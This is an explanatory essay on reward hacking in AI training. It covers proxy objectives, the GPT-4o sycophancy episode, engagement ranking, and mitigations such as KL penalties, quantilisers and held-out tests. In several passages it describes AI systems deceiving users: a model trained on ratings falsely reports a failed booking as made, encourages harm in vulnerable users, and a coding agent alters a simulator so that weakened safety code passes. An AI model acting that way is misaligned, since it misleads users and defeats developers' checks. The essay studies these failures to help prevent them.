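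The three answers show how demanding the standard is. A better reward might rank them correctly, scoring the careful answer 0.62, the vague one 0.60 and the one that promises success 0.40. A policy that gives the careful answer 80 per cent of the time and promises success the other 20 per cent has an average reward of 0.576 and an average quality of 0.80. A policy that is always vague has a higher average reward but a lower average quality, both 0.60. Switching from the mixed policy to the vague one therefore counts as hacking, even though the reward ranks the individual answers correctly.

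If the company had to choose one of the three answers and always give it, there would be only three policies. The reward would rank them correctly, so it could not be hacked. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist when the set of policies is finite. This result could apply to a company choosing among five finished models, but it doesn't help much during training, which adjusts probabilities continuously.

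However, whether a proxy is hackable is a poor predictor of how much harm optimising it will cause. Strong optimisation of the better reward leads to the careful answer, the best of the three, and only a system that has not optimised very far might switch to vagueness. The theorem rules out a guarantee for almost every proxy, but the loss from optimising a hackable proxy can range from none to total.

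### Proxies that omit something people need

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses how omitting part of what a person values from a system's reward can cause very large losses. In the paper's model, the world has several attributes, each of which is a source of utility for the person the system serves. Resources are limited, so getting more of one attribute eventually means having less of another. The system's reward depends on only some of the attributes, so as the system optimises, it moves resources from the omitted attributes to the rewarded ones.

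They give conditions under which every proxy that omits an attribute ends in disaster. Roughly, the person must care about every attribute, the system must be able to keep reducing the omitted ones, and a low enough level of any one of them must outweigh all the gains possible elsewhere. The result depends mostly on the last condition. Suppose that the lonely user divides ten free hours a week between the assistant (a hours) and her friends (f hours), and that the company rewards only time with the assistant. Here are three invented formulas for her welfare.

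| Hours with assistant and friends | Both essential: ln a + ln f | Partly interchangeable: √a + √f | Fully interchangeable: a + f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 2.20 | 4.00 | 10 |
| 5 and 5 | 3.22 | 4.47 | 10 |
| 9 and 1 | 2.20 | 4.00 | 10 |
| 9.99 and 0.01 | −2.30 | 3.26 | 10 |

The reward pushes her towards the bottom row whichever formula describes her welfare. If friendship is essential, her welfare falls without limit as her time with friends approaches zero. If the two are partly interchangeable, she ends up about 29 per cent below her best, and if they are fully interchangeable, she loses nothing. Much of the disagreement about the fragility of value is about which of these formulas human welfare resembles. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom, which repeats one excellent experience for ever, is disturbing because variety seems essential and excellence cannot make up for its absence.

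Optimisation helps her at first under the first two formulas, as it did in the three-answer example. If the company looked again when she was spending five hours on each, it could add friendship to the reward before doing any harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly argue that designing a reward should be an interactive process rather than something a developer does once.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses everyday proxies, such as test scores for education and step counts for health. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth finds the missing-attribute result insightful but thinks it considers too narrow a class of proxies. A proxy can respond to everything people care about and still be simpler than human value. The objection is good because a reward model trained on many thousands of comparisons probably responds at least slightly to most things that annotators notice. It is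 more likely to give some of them too little weight than to leave them out.

Cross and colleagues therefore studied proxies that include every attribute but trade them off differently. Consider a system that plans a restaurant's meals and whose proxy includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. It can buy cheap ingredients and serve many people, or buy expensive ones and serve fewer people better. The system will never waste money, since waste lowers both attributes, so it ends up somewhere on the frontier where more of one means less of the other. But for any point on that frontier, some proxy of this type makes it optimal, including the point where the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and nobody enjoys them.

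How much value people lose when the weights are wrong depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose people value 2a + b and the system maximises a + 2b. If the possible combinations lie on a quarter circle, the system's choice gives people 80 per cent of the highest value available. If they lie on the straight line a + b = 1, it gives them 50 per cent. The worst possible outcome requires a set of possibilities with an unusual shape, which Cross and colleagues describe as "not terribly natural". So wrong weights usually seem less dangerous than missing attributes, which fits what Pan and colleagues found when they tested nine flawed rewards.

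Small errors in an objective's weights can still be serious when the system can collect the misplaced reward repeatedly. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy is correct except that it gives a little reward for reaching an instrumental goal, which matters only as a step towards something else. Reaching the real goal gives a reward of M, but the system must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy gives M/20 for each step spent at the instrumental goal. If each trip to the real goal took 100 steps, the system would average M/100 per step by making these trips, and five times that by staying at the instrumental goal. It therefore stays there forever and never achieves anything of value. Similarly, an assistant slightly rewarded for the size of a user's savings might advise the user to keep saving throughout retirement.

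### One wrong value at a railway junction

The most extreme results in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* concern proxies that are right almost everywhere. In the paper's scenario, developers train a system, check that its values are close enough to human ones, and then release it to optimise the world. Cross and colleagues call the system's values catastrophic if unlimited optimisation drives expected human value to its lowest possible level, regardless of the starting point or optimisation method.

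In one example, a system controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Both trains can go straight, either one can turn, or both can turn and crash.

| Outcome | Human value | System's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system's values agree with people's on three of the four outcomes, but it will cause a crash if it optimises hard enough. The Boltzmann optimiser, one of the paper's optimisation methods, uses the RLHF formula above but replaces the reward with the system's value for an outcome, and 1/λ with optimising power k. The next table shows the results from two starting points. In the first, all four outcomes are equally likely. In the second, the crash has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other three outcomes are equally likely.

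| Power k | Crash probability, equal start | Human value, equal start | Crash probability, rare start | Human value, rare start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 | 31% | 0.62 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 99% | 0.01 |

From an equal start, optimisation does harm immediately. When the crash starts out rare, the system improves the railway for some time before wrecking it. The second pattern is more worrying in practice because the operator has a good safety record by the time the harm appears.

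Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no outcome as perfect, meaning worth exactly 1, a proxy with a single wrong value can be catastrophic. It only has to give the worst outcome a value of 1. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million possible settings, so even a guarantee that at most one value in a million was wrong would not rule out a catastrophic proxy. If people do consider some outcomes perfect, a catastrophic proxy must also undervalue all of those, so it needs more errors when there are more perfect outcomes. With 100 perfect outcomes out of 1,000, it needs at least 101 errors.

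The result is worse for developers when outcomes vary continuously. Suppose a test checks that a proxy almost never differs from human values by more than a tiny amount. However strict the test, some proxy passes it and is still catastrophic. The proof constructs one by taking the true values and adding a very thin spike of high value at the worst outcome. If the spike covered one outcome in a million, testing 10,000 randomly chosen outcomes would miss it about 99 per cent of the time.

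### Whether the worst case is likely

These proofs show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues describe the proxy with the spike as not particularly natural, and expect that most natural proxies that passed a strict test would be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require a probability for each proxy that training might produce. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, but the usual mathematical definition of simplicity depends on a choice of computer, and that choice can give any particular function almost any probability.

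Errors do much less harm when they fall at random. If the railway system gave one randomly chosen outcome a random value between 0 and 1, it would choose the crash only 2.5 per cent of the time, and human value would average about 0.83 instead of 0.9. A mistakenly high value on exactly the worst outcome requires either very bad luck or someone who put it there.

Random errors do much more harm when the optimiser has many outcomes to search. If 1 per cent of a million outcomes have random values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest of those 10,000 values will almost certainly exceed 0.999. Unless a correctly valued outcome scores higher, a perfect optimiser will pick one of the mistakes. That amounts to choosing an outcome more or less at random, and the result could be mediocre or terrible depending on what most outcomes are like.

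Katja Grace doubts that human value is fragile, partly because of the kind of errors she expects. In the standard examples, a hand-written description of value leaves out something enormous, such as consciousness or boredom. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A system that has learned faces from examples doesn't make that mistake, and its slightly wrong idea of a face usually still produces something very face-like. She expects learned values to be imperfect in the same harmless way.

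The comparison is persuasive about typical outputs, but producing a typical face takes little optimisation pressure. Searching all possible images for the one that a face detector scores highest takes far more, and the winner may not look much like a face. An assistant that gives ordinary good advice differs in the same way from one trained for a long time against a score of good advice. Grace's argument therefore gives good reason to expect learned objectives to work over a wider range than hand-written ones, but enough optimisation would still make them fail.

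Grace also argues that fragility matters most if a system with slightly wrong values takes over suddenly and nobody can correct it afterwards. If AI systems instead gain influence gradually while people go on modifying them, the outcome depends on how fast the systems push the world in a bad direction compared with how fast people can push back. Laws and social pressure already partly restrain corporations and individuals whose aims differ from the general good. Grace regards the relative speed of AI systems and human correction as an empirical question that few people have studied.

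She seems largely right about the advice assistant. The company can retrain it, and a bad year for its users is a serious harm that still leaves room for correction. But the company has to detect the harm first. If loneliness takes a year to show in surveys and the company releases a new version every month, a dozen versions will have gone out by then. Her argument gets weaker as systems gain the ability to act on their own, because some of their mistakes will be irreversible.

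### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that under certain conditions almost any fixed objective that rewards outcomes will lead a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe. This is a stronger claim than that bad proxies exist. The paper calls objectives that reward outcomes consequentialist, in contrast to objectives that judge actions directly, such as imitating what a person would do.

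Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best result of a policy that contains no information about the world or about what people want. A robot with an untrained neural network, for example, would probably just fall over, leaving the world much as it was. The second is the result of competently maximising a reward unrelated to what people want. A superintelligent robot doing this might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The researchers assume that the second result is far worse than the first and set the threshold for catastrophe somewhere between the two.

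Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that manages the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. An incompetent agent could hardly do this much damage, since nobody would accept its code. The developers could fix this fault once they had seen it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible faults to exclude in advance.

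Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a proxy must contain about the true reward if a fully capable system is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ D / p

Here p is the probability that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome is easiest to attain. D measures how far the threshold lies above the result of maximising an unrelated reward. If the threshold is V and the unrelated reward yields ε (its average result plus half a standard deviation), then in bits

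D = V·log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V)·log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))

Dividing by p matters because any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible. The proxy therefore needs a long list of safe outcomes, on average about 1/p of them, to include one that is attainable. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes, which would make a safe objective impractical to specify.

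This estimate seems less secure than the theorem. An exact description of an outcome may take terabytes, but D depends instead on how rare safe outcomes are. With V = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. Even if p is one in a billion, the minimum is then 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes. To reach terabytes for each outcome, safe outcomes have to be unimaginably rare. That could be true of all possible arrangements of matter, but Grace and those who think value is fragile disagree about this.

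The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other, or about which outcomes are attainable. Learning that one train crash is bad would therefore give a proxy no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups with the same value. Learning the value of one outcome then reveals the value of every other outcome in its group, but nothing about the other groups.

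Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping doesn't help much if similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. That assumption doesn't hold for some groups, such as all futures in which the man keeps enough money for his retirement. A capable adviser could nearly always bring about some future in that group, even if most of the individual futures in it were impossible. If p for the group were 0.5, the minimum in the example above would fall from 290 megabytes to about 5 bits. The result is therefore strongest for a system that faces outcomes unlike any that people have judged, and weakest where human judgements generalise well. Marklund and colleagues present their results as applying to any objective that current industrial methods produce, but these assumptions don't support so broad a claim.

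They also prove a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. For any limit on how much information a proxy may contain, however low, there is some proxy within that limit and some level of optimisation pressure that together give better results than an uninformed policy. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others, so that the proxy has something to select. In the three-answer example, moderate pressure also gives the best result. Much practical work therefore tries to limit optimisation, for instance by penalising movement away from the starting model or by using quantilisers, which choose at random from the better actions.

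Goldilocks' Law doesn't specify how much optimisation pressure is right, or whether a particular proxy is one of the useful ones. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can find the breaking point in advance. They add that a trained model never fully achieves its objective, so a gap would remain even if the objective were perfect. For example, because its data are finite, a model may learn to recognise insects by the leaves behind them and fail when the background changes. Since developers can't mathematically distinguish harmless gaps from dangerous ones, Maier and colleagues consider severe failure the plausible default under strong optimisation, and call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems.

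Being unable to rule out a dangerous gap is weak evidence that one exists, so "default" seems too strong. The argument about the breaking point is harder to answer. In the three-answer example, the best λ is about 0.035, but calculating it required knowing the true quality of every answer, including one that the untrained model almost never gave.

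## Testing a proxy and limiting how hard it is optimised

A company training a real assistant has to find the right amount of training by measurement. It trains the assistant for a while, checks whether users are better off, and stops when more training no longer helps them. The check is of little use if it measures the same thing as the reward, as OpenAI found in 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

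OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

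A useful signal can make the reward favour flattery if it is given too much weight. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 0.5 higher. If ratings make up 30 per cent of the reward, the honest answer leads by 0.06. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, and enough training will make flattery a habit even with that small lead.

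OpenAI's standard evaluations before release found no problem, but none of them tracked sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new model also liked it, judging by their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as wrong.

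The user trial was very unlikely to catch the fault, because it relied on the same kind of approval that training had just increased. The testers' unease was the only warning that did not come from the ratings. In its first explanation, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since said that it will block a release over behavioural problems even when the trial results look good.

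OpenAI's account contains no figures for how much each change contributed, so we can't tell how much of the failure was due to the ratings. OpenAI did correct the fault quickly. It changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the old version on the Monday. But flattery is easy to notice, and the internet was full of examples within days. People would not have noticed so quickly if an update had left them slightly lonelier after a year.

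### Engagement and what users say they want

Social media companies have optimised a proxy of this kind for much longer. In 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten types of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted. For each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each post, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

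| Effect of engagement ranking, compared with newest first | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Users want to see such posts (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Users want to see such posts (political posts) | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger (all posts) | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger (political posts) | +0.75 |
| User's view of political opponents after reading | −0.17 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. A company that judged the ranking by time spent, or even by the average of what users said they wanted, would have considered it a mild success. The average didn't show the loss in the political posts.

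Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the posts by users' answers. The selected posts were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because the re-ranking dropped posts from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. Stated preferences are therefore also a flawed proxy, although the re-ranking had only about twenty posts per user to choose from. It is also unclear whether the effects last. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Instagram that found that ranking had no significant effect on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

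A more recent study of X (formerly Twitter) points the same way. It found that users are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with than with posts they agree with (Stanford, 2026). Replies seem to be an important part of the mechanism. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, people reply to posts that offend their values, and the algorithm learns from the replies to show them more such posts, even when they replied to object.

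### Manipulation learned from users' ratings

An assistant writes its own answers and can adapt them to the person it is talking to, whereas a feed can only choose among posts that other people have written. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the effects of training an assistant on its users' ratings. The study started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained for safety. In each round, simulated users talked to the model and gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and training then made the approved kinds of answer more likely. The conversations covered 28 scenarios, with 128,000 different openings.

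Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In conversations that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage violence, theft or drug use in users who wanted encouragement.

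In these experiments every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for the therapy conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated those conversations with a mixed population, in which only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when its prompt did not describe the users as gullible. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o episode; 2 per cent of them would be 10 million people.

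Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another language model discard harmful conversations before training worked better, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk users out of making one, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Published tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the harmful behaviour. The model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored no differently than it had before training.

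The evidence is limited because Williams and colleagues invented the users, so the experiments show what training does if some people reward harmful answers, but not how many such people exist. The models were also small by today's standards, although the same pattern appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. The result on targeting is still persuasive because it only requires that some real users reward encouragement that is bad for them, and it would be surprising if none ever did.

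### Rewards that the system can change

In those experiments each user had fixed tastes, and the model learned to exploit them. A system that talks to someone for months may also change her tastes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They let the person's reward function depend on her state of mind, which the system can alter.

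In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob, or do nothing. Bob dislikes this material, so the first exposure earns a reward of −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further exposure at 100. If doing nothing earns 0, three exposures earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises total reward, with each step scored by Bob's preferences at the time, will therefore convert him whenever it has more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on engagement implicitly optimise this sort of objective.

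Judging everything by Bob's original preferences instead works well if he would stand by them. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep supplying conspiracy theories and have no incentive to let him change his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for people whose preferences change. Each objective either leads to influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that in many situations the only acceptable action is to do nothing. Shortening the period over which the system adds up its rewards removes some of the incentive to influence people, but it can create other incentives to do so.

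A system that optimised the lonely user's life satisfaction, measured after a year, could raise it by lowering what she expects from friendship. The company should therefore use life satisfaction to test the assistant, rather than adding it to the reward as soon as the data arrive. It should also record facts that a change of outlook can't alter, such as how often she sees other people.

### An independent measure and a rule for stopping

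These cases suggest a procedure. The company keeps at least one measure of welfare out of training altogether and compares it with the proxy as training goes on. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, states the warning sign as a pair of inequalities between one stage of training, t, and the next:

proxy(t+1) > proxy(t), while measure(t+1) < measure(t)

For the advice assistant, the steps would be roughly these:

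1. Before training starts, choose a measure whose source contributes nothing to the reward. A panel of doctors, financial advisers and counsellors could judge conversations, together with what the user did in the following month.
2. Save a copy of the model at regular intervals, and record its proxy score, its score on the measure and how far it has moved from the starting model.
3. Decide in advance how large a fall in the measure will count as real.
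4. When the proxy rises and the measure falls by more than that, stop and go back to the copy with the highest measure.
5. Test that copy again on new conversations, because part of its lead will have been luck.

The third step matters because the measure is noisy. If the panel judges 500 conversations for each copy and approves of about 80 per cent, the difference between two copies has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, or about 2.5 points with 2,000 conversations. If the assistant has learned to harm 2 per cent of its users and treats everyone else as before, the approval rate falls by at most 2 points, so even the larger sample would probably miss it. Only about ten of 500 randomly chosen conversations would involve those users. The panel should therefore judge extra conversations from people who seem dependent or distressed, and report them separately. Williams and colleagues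 also recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, since other test questions may never trigger the behaviour.

Something can also be wrong when the independent measure hasn't fallen. Wahi describes a production system that looked for defects and explained its findings, and a language model that judged the explanations. A revision to the system's prompt raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. Nobody had retrained the model, so a company that tested only after training would have missed this. Companies should also test after changing prompts, and treat a large rise in the proxy with no rise in the independent measure as a warning.

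Researchers have tried to predict the turning point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the 2022 study of increasingly long answers mentioned earlier, fitted simple curves to the true reward. When a system picks the best of several drafts, the curve is d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of distance from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β). However, the "true" reward in the experiments came from a larger reward model, not from people.

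Later work suggests that a single curve is too simple. Wahi, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) describe four patterns when a system selects among drafts: the true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. In the last case, a rule that stops at the first clear fall gives up some quality. That is usually the better mistake, since a company can resume training more easily than it can undo a year of bad advice. Developers can still compare methods by plotting results against distance from the starting model, but they have to measure the curve's shape for themselves.

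### Held-out proxies

A single independent measure has blind spots too. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes a way to use many. Developers already keep some examples out of training to check that a machine learning system hasn't simply memorised the rest, and the paper suggests doing the same with requirements.

Their example is a self-driving car. Imitating human drivers is a natural proxy, but humans roll through stop signs, and a model can improve its average score by predicting ordinary driving more precisely while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards. They therefore replace the single score with many requirements, each with a measure of failure, a set of situations to apply it in, and a threshold for what is acceptable. They aim to minimise the probability that the system violates a randomly drawn requirement. Once the car imitates humans well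 enough, imitating them more closely does not lower that probability and cannot make up for hitting a pedestrian.

The company could write 1,000 requirements for its assistant in this form, such as sending people with urgent symptoms to a doctor or asking who else owns the money before discussing an investment. It would train the assistant on 700 of them and keep 300 back for testing. If the assistant met 99 per cent of the 700 but only 80 per cent of the 300, it would mostly have learned the particular requirements it trained on. If it met all 300, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the assistant would violate fewer than about 1 per cent of requirements of that kind.

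Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua want to know not only whether the system violates a requirement but also by how much. They square the amount by which its average failure exceeds the threshold, and call the difference between the average of these squares for all requirements and for the training requirements the misalignment gap. To estimate the gap to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, their basic method needs

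N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² new requirements, with k = 1/ε examples of each

(both rounded up). It also needs the same number of examples from the training requirements. For ε = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, that means 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 examples in total. For ε = 0.01 it means more than 350,000 requirements. A refined version of the method needs fewer examples.

A company won't get thousands of thoughtful requirements from a committee. It could ask a language model to write them, but they might miss whatever the model misses. More fundamentally, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge, the held-out requirements have to represent what people actually want. If nobody thinks of loneliness, it will be missing from both groups of requirements and the assistant will pass. The average can also hide a disastrous failure on one requirement in a thousand.

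The guarantee also assumes that the model is final before the evaluation begins. If the company tests thirty versions on the same 300 requirements and releases the winner, it has started to optimise for those requirements. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns of a related problem, in which developers keep repairing an evaluator while the model keeps adapting to it, until the evaluator and the model end up with the same blind spots. The company therefore needs a supply of new requirements, and should reserve some to use only once, just before release.

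### The KL penalty

Tests tell a developer when to stop, while a restraint limits how far the model can go wrong between tests. The usual restraint is the penalty for departing from the starting model. As Wang and colleagues write it, apart from the choice of symbols, training maximises

average reward − λ · KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y, π₀(y) is the starting model's, and λ is the penalty's strength, as before.

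In the three-answer example, the starting model promised success 2 per cent of the time and weighed the risks carefully 49 per cent of the time. A model that always promised success would have a KL divergence of ln(1/0.02), or 3.9, and one that was always careful would have 0.7. With λ = 0.01, the penalties are 0.039 and 0.007. The difference of 0.032 is larger than the promise's 0.02 advantage in reward, so the careful model scores higher. With λ = 0.005, the difference is only 0.016, so the model that promises success scores higher. The penalty works here because the starting model rarely gave the bad answer. It would penalise an equally rare excellent answer just as much, so the developer gives up some capability.

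Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the penalty can fail completely if the reward sometimes contains enormous errors. Suppose that a fraction 1/M² of the starting model's answers receive a reward of at least M, and that these rewards are all errors, so the answers are no better for the user than ordinary ones. Training then makes a few of these answers slightly more common.

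| Mistaken reward | Frequency at the start | Frequency after training | Added to average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 |

The second model has ten times the extra reward of the first, although it is closer to its starting point. Continuing in this way can make the reward arbitrarily high and the KL divergence arbitrarily low, while users gain nothing. Statisticians call such errors heavy-tailed. If high rewards became rare much faster, with a frequency of e^(−M) for a reward of M, raising the average reward by 100 through answers with a reward of 10,000 would require a KL divergence of about 100, and the penalty would prevent it.

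Kwa and colleagues tested some open reward models and found errors consistent with the harmless, light-tailed kind. A company can also cap its rewards so that no single answer receives an extremely high one. The danger seems greater when the reward is a measure such as revenue or hours of use, which has no upper limit and where a few users can account for a large part of the total.

### Quantilisers

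A quantiliser limits optimisation more directly. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximising. The system starts with a source of reasonably safe actions, such as the answers of an untrained assistant or a human adviser. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the best fraction q, instead of taking the top one.

This limits the probability of harm even when nobody knows which actions are harmful. Picking from the top tenth makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was, and picking from the top fraction q makes it at most 1/q times as likely. The probability of harm therefore can't exceed 1/q times the base rate, whatever is wrong with the proxy.

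| Base rate of harm | q | Highest possible rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 (no selection) | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10% |

The worst case occurs when the proxy ranks every harmful action near the top. An assistant can apply the method by writing 100 drafts and choosing one at random from the ten that score highest. The usual practice of choosing the highest-scoring of n drafts has a similar bound. The chosen draft can be harmful only if at least one of the n is, so the harm rate is at most n times that of a single draft.

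With q = 0.5 in the three-answer example, the assistant promises success 4 per cent of the time and is careful the rest of the time, giving an average quality of 0.88. With q = 0.1, it promises success 20 per cent of the time and average quality falls to 0.80. With q = 0.02, it always promises success.

A quantiliser can never find an action that its safe source would not have produced, so one based on an ordinary adviser will do about as well as that adviser on a good day. The source also has to be safe. Even with a base rate of 0.1 per cent, a bound of 1 per cent allows 10,000 harmful answers in every million. The bound covers only one choice at a time, so the risk can add up quickly if a plan involves a hundred choices and a single bad one can ruin it.

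### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Another method asks which true rewards are compatible with what the developer knows, and trains the system to do well even under the worst of them. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the developer knows roughly how well the proxy correlates with the true reward for the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the untrained assistant. Many rewards have that correlation. Liu and colleagues derive how much a new policy is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy under all of them:

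guaranteed gain = r·G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

Here r is the correlation and G is the policy's gain on the proxy. Each gain is measured in standard deviations of its own reward. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and it grows very quickly when the policy often does things the reference policy rarely did.

In the three-answer example, r is 0.88. Always being careful gives G = 0.97 and χ² = 1.04, so the guaranteed gain is 0.70. Always promising success gives a higher G of 1.25, but χ² is 49, so the guaranteed gain is −2.2. The developer could reject that policy without learning what happened to the restaurant.

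The best policy under this rule gives a careful answer about 95.5 per cent of the time and promises success the other 4.5 per cent. The occasional promises are a hedge, because promising success is the good answer under some of the possible true rewards. Here is how this rule compares with the other two restraints.

| Restraint | Share of answers that promise success | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
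| KL penalty, λ = 0.035 | 7% | 0.86 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.005 | 69% | 0.56 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |
| Worst plausible reward, r = 0.88 | 4.5% | 0.88 |

The first two restraints work well only at the right setting, which a developer wouldn't know. The third requires the correlation r, but in this example any assumed value up to about 0.999 leads to the same policy. Errors in r matter little here because there are only three possible answers, and they matter more in real systems.

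Liu and colleagues tested the method in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, glucose control and tomato watering, and on a language model task. The language model task used a very small reward model as the proxy for a much larger one. Policies trained with the method had better worst-case results than those from ORPO, an earlier method that penalises moving away from the reference policy, and remained competitive on the true reward. In the language model task, the method also had a better worst case than combining several reward models, a common precaution that improved the true reward only slightly.

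The assumed correlations ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Liu and colleagues chose them by trying several values, and say that nobody has a principled way to pick the best one. They also acknowledge that preparing for every possible reward can make a system too cautious. One remedy is to consider only rewards built from a known list of features, such as commuting time and acceleration. Their version did best when the list was right, but lost its advantage when the true reward included features missing from the list. For an assistant, caution would mean staying close to answers that are already common. The method would treat an unusual suggestion that could have transformed someone's life much like the promise of success.

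### Repairing a reward

All these restraints leave the faulty reward as it is. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, instead correct it as its faults come to light. They start with a hand-written reward and train a policy on it. People then compare what this policy does with what a reference policy does, software learns a correction to the reward from their choices, and the cycle repeats:

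repaired reward = original reward + learned correction

The correction is designed to change the original reward as little as possible, leaving it alone where it already ranks two outcomes correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the method favours lowering the reward of the worse outcome over raising that of the better one, because reward hacking usually exploits a reward that is too high. In the earlier traffic example, cars learned to block a ramp because the reward counted average speed. A few comparisons with human driving would lower the reward for blocking the ramp and leave the rest of the formula intact.

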